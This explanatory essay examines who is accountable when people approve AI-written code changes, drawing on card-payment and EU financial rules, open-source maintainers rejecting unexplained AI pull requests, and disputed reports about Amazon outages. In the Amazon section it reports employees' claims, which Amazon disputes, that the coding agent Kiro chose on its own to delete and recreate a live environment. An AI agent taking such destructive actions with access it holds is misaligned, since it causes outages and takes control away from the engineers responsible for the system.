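Companies that handle payment card data must follow a security standard called PCI DSS, which would apply to the late-fee system if the billing software stored customers' card numbers. The PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI DSS v4.0.1 SAQ D for Merchants* (2024), a self-assessment questionnaire, sets out the requirement to review custom software for security weaknesses and correct them before release. People or automated tools can do the review. If people do it, the reviewer must know about code review and secure programming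 and must not have written the code, and management must approve the change. "Management" can be anyone with formal responsibility for releases who neither wrote nor reviewed the code.

A reviewer can meet these conditions without knowing anything about the system. WithPCI's page on requirement 6.2.3.1 reproduces good-practice advice that reviewers should work on applications they know and read small amounts of code at a time, but they aren't required to follow it. The review is also about security, and a late fee that is a cent too high isn't a security weakness, so the port that rounds could pass a compliant review.

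An AI reviewer could probably do the review, since the standard allows automated review. Oddly, the rules about an independent reviewer and management approval apply only when people review the code. However, a separate requirement covers every change to a live system. The company must document the reason for the change and its effect on security, get approval from authorised parties, test the change, and have a way to return to a secure state if it fails.

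An AI probably can't be one of those authorised parties. According to the PCI Security Standards Council's *AI Principles*, AI systems cannot take on responsibility, so companies should not let them give management-level approval, though they may provide input to a person's decision. The council also wants a person involved somewhere in creating and releasing software, and a single individual responsible for what an AI system does. These principles are non-binding guidance, and they allow very light oversight. For software patches, the council accepts that a person might give one blanket approval, if a risk analysis supports it, instead of approving each system separately.

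The PCI Security Standards Council applies the same reasoning to the assessors who check whether companies comply. Under its *Integrating Artificial Intelligence in PCI Assessments* (2025), AI can help analyse data and review documents, but the human assessor remains responsible for the final report.

### Rules for financial firms

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022), known as the Digital Operational Resilience Act or DORA, covers the financial sector, and detailed EU rules adopted under it apply to every software change a firm makes. The part of the firm that approves a change must be independent of the parts that request it and carry it out. The firm must document the change's purpose, scope and expected outcomes, test the change, and plan how to abandon it or recover if it goes wrong. The firm must also review the source code of its own software before use, with tests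 that examine the code and tests that run it.

The European Union's *Article 38 ICT project and change management* (2024) sets a simpler rule for some smaller firms, which requires them to record, test, assess, approve, implement and verify every change in a controlled way.

The requirement to document expected outcomes could help a port like the late-fee routine more than the code review would. If a bank has to write "every account will pay the same fee as before", someone can test that statement, and a person in accounts can question it. But the rules don't require the approver to understand the code or know the reasons for the old fees.

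DORA is less clear than the card standard about whether an AI reviewer's approval would be enough. An AI tool could do much of the source code review. For approval, the rules require independence between "functions", meaning parts of an organisation, but don't specify whether a person has to make each decision. If the developers who run the coding agent also write the AI reviewer's instructions and can switch it off, they are in effect approving their own work, even if the two models come from different companies. A bank would have a better case if a separate risk team controlled the reviewer and a named person on that team answered for its decisions. In *ICT Change Management under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA)*, Malta's financial regulator (MFSA) expects firms to assess the risks of new technologies such as AI and to approve changes before they go live.

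Recent guidance from other regulators doesn't settle the question either, because it concerns AI in general and not the code that AI writes. In April 2026, US bank regulators replaced their guidance on the risks of using models, but left out generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", American Banker reports. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority has made no new AI rules, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. Existing rules apply, including those that hold senior managers accountable, and the authority has indicated that guidance will follow at the end of 2026. FINRA, which oversees US brokers, comes closer with a warning, quoted in Diagrid's *The 2026 Compliance Checklist for AI Agents in Banking*, about agents that act "without human validation and approval". But a firm could meet that concern by having Maria approve a change that nobody understands,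 and all these rules share that weakness.

### Contributors who cannot explain their code

Open-source projects can insist on understanding more easily than companies can, because they can turn a change down. In the best-known case, Joel Reymont submitted about 13,000 lines of AI-written code to OCaml, a programming language, in 2025. The code would have helped programmers debug compiled OCaml programs. stein (2025) quotes him as saying he had not written "a single line of code" but had guided the AI over several days. He wrote of one choice in the code, "Beats me. AI decided to do so and I didn't question it."

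The maintainers rejected the pull request. 21CTO's *Why OCaml Maintainers Rejected a 13,000‑Line AI‑Generated Pull Request* attributes the rejection to copyright concerns, a lack of people to review it, and a poor fit with how the project works. At 400 lines an hour, reading it would take more than 32 hours, or about eight days at four hours a day. Osmani (2026), in *AI writes code faster. Your job is still to prove it works*, adds that the code wasn't necessarily bad, and that the maintainers found AI-written code "more taxing" to review than human-written code. They decided that finding out whether the change was correct would take more work than they could spare, and the contributor couldn't do much of that work for them.

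OCaml's maintainers did not ban AI. A participant in the forum discussion *Rejecting AI-generated code* describes their policy as fairly lenient and "merit-based", and mentions a core maintainer who sometimes uses AI for less central parts such as tests. The same discussion links to a list of projects that refuse AI-written code altogether.

Other maintainers accept AI-written code only from people who understand it. In *AI-generated enhancements and examples for StaticCompiler.jl*, a maintainer of a package for the Julia language closed a large AI-written change and invited the contributor to submit smaller ones that the contributor had reviewed and understood. The maintainer pointed out that anyone could ask a model for 20,000 unreviewed lines with fake tests. If a contributor can't explain such a change, the project could have generated it without them.

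The project also has to maintain the code for years after the contributor has moved on. In *Rethinking the AI-Tool Use Policy for the agentic era*, a contributor to the Mojo language argues that adding code is easy but maintaining it is hard, citing a very simple file they wrote that the maintainers had since needed to change several times.

Osmani recommends a similar rule for companies, that nobody should commit code they can't explain. He asks how an engineer fixing a failure at two in the morning will manage if the author couldn't say why the code works. Applied strictly, this rule would block the late-fee port forever, because nobody can explain the exemption. A more useful version would require people to explain what they changed, not everything they inherited. "We copied the exemption exactly because we don't know why it exists" would then be a good explanation of the port, while "The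 AI left it out" would still be unacceptable. A contributor can also get a fluent explanation from a model, so a maintainer learns more by asking what the code will do with a particular input.

### Whoever merges it owns it

Some companies assign responsibility afterwards instead of demanding an explanation first. Kalache (2026), in *Nobody wants to review 1,000 lines of AI-generated code*, collected the views of five engineering leaders for Rootly, which sells incident-management tools. One described companies where whoever merges a change owns it for the next ninety days, whichever agent wrote it. Kalache doesn't name these companies or say whether the rule reduced failures. At another leader's company, every piece of AI-written code has a named human owner, who reviews it first. A second person then reviews it, mainly so that someone else knows the code if the owner is away or leaves.

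The ninety-day rule gives people a reason to learn about a change before they merge it, and makes clear whom to call when something breaks. But an engineer who merges five changes every working day would own about 320 of them at any moment, and couldn't know much about most of them. Ninety days is also short for billing, where a change to the year-end program merged in February won't run until months after its owner's responsibility has expired.

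### The Amazon outages

In March 2026, the Financial Times reported that Amazon would require a senior engineer to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Rogelberg's *‘Proceed with caution’* (2026) traces the report to an email from Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, about a meeting on recent outages. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* presented the rule as fact. Amazon denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools.

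Nobody disputes that the website failed. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, describes four serious incidents in one week, including one that kept shoppers from checking out for six hours. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* cites reports of 6.3 million lost orders from a single outage on March 5. The dispute is about what part AI played, there and in an earlier failure at Amazon's cloud business:

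| Claim | Source of the claim | Amazon's position |
|---|---|---|
| An AI tool played a part in one retail incident | Amazon | An engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki |
| AI-written code caused retail outages | Press reports | False |
| AI-assisted changes had contributed to a series of incidents since the third quarter of 2025 | A draft internal document seen by the Financial Times | Only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools |
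| An AI agent caused a 13-hour cloud outage in December 2025 | Unnamed employees | A person had set up access wrongly, and the disruption was very limited |

Someone removed the line about AI-assisted changes from the internal document before the meeting, according to the Financial Times, which saw both versions. The two versions alone don't show whether Amazon wanted to hide an embarrassing finding or someone checked the draft and found the line was wrong.

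The reports about approval may conflict less than they appear to. According to Canadian Occupational Safety, internal Amazon documents describe a 90-day "reset" for about 335 critical retail systems, during which changes need extra approvals and more thorough documentation. If that applies to every critical change, whether a person or an AI wrote it, then Amazon tightened its approvals but could still truthfully deny making a special rule for AI.

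Amazon's account of the retail incident shows how responsibility can depend on what people call the cause. Amazon attributed the incident to an engineer's error that its systems allowed to spread too far, and said the cause was unrelated to AI. In the same statement, it acknowledged that the engineer was following bad advice from an AI tool. Someone could reasonably blame the engineer, the tool, whoever let the wiki go out of date, or the people who hadn't limited how far one mistake could spread. The outdated wiki is especially relevant to teams with legacy systems. If the billing department has an old page stating that all fees round to the nearest cent, an AI tool might well find it and treat it as current.

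The cloud case raises the same problem. According to Gizmodo's *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI-Caused Outage on Humans*, employees told the Financial Times that Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, was working on its own when it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon attributed the disruption to "user error", a misconfigured role that it said could have caused the same trouble with any tool. The disruption affected one service in one region, and Amazon says no customers contacted it about the problem. In its reply, Amazon doesn't say whether Kiro deleted anything. flyingpenguin's *AWS in Panic Mode to Coverup AI Caused Outage*, a hostile commentary, calls Amazon's explanation "blame displacement" because it treats an agent's decision as a person's mistake.

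Both accounts could be right. If the employees' story is true, a person gave the agent too much access and the agent then used it badly. Amazon's new safeguards fit that reading, since they include mandatory review by a colleague before anyone gets access to live systems. But no public evidence shows that anyone in either case approved AI-written code they couldn't follow. The incidents illustrate how people argue over blame, but they are weak evidence about whether a senior engineer's approval prevents outages.

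### Does the approver only absorb the blame?

People usually deserve blame for a bad outcome only if they could have foreseen it and done something about it. Reading the code didn't enable Maria to do either. On this argument, her approval makes the port no safer and only determines whom the company will blame if it fails. People who study automation sometimes call someone in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that takes the force of a crash.

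Her signature could make things worse. The company gains from a fast migration while Maria carries the personal risk, so her superiors have less reason to pay for better tests. Colleagues who see that a manager has approved the port may check it less carefully. Amazon's statement about "user error" is an imperfect example, because whoever configures access to a system has real control over it, and Maria has less control over the port.

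Maria can refuse the change without reading the code. The card standard already relies on approvers like her, since its management approver can be someone who neither wrote nor reviewed the software. She can ask whether the month-end program in accounts accepted the new fees, and whether anyone compared bills for the company's oldest customers. If nobody can tell her, she can withhold approval until someone can. An AI reviewer has no job or reputation to lose, so it has less reason to ask these questions than someone who will have to explain a failure.

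An example with invented numbers shows how this could work. Suppose the port has a 10% chance of containing a fault that would cost the company $500,000. Running the old and new systems side by side for a month would cost $20,000 and catch 80% of such faults. The expected saving is

0.10 × 0.80 × $500,000 = $40,000

so the company should do it. If Maria answers only for the deadline, she will probably skip the extra month. If she also answers for faults, she has a reason to insist on it. But if she answers only for faults, she might insist even if the month cost $100,000, which is more than it would save. Blame alone can make people too cautious, or lead them to collect paperwork that protects them without making the change any safer.

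This argument rests on incentives rather than measurement, and it fails if Maria can't really refuse. If her director can overrule her or will find a more agreeable approver, the critics are right and her signature mostly protects the director. The same is true if she has too little time. With 24 changes a day to approve, she would have at most 20 minutes for each.

The critics' argument is therefore strongest against companies that make people responsible for a change without giving them the power to reject it. A company can avoid much of the problem by recording what each person vouches for. An engineer could vouch for the comparison with the old routine, and someone in accounts for the bills they checked. Maria would then sign a narrower statement that she knows nobody can explain the 1991 exemption, has seen the evidence that the port preserves it, and accepts the remaining risk on the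 company's behalf. If the exemption later fails because the new platform stored the wrong opening dates, it will be fair to ask her whether anyone checked those dates, but not why she missed a fault in the code, since the fault was in the data.
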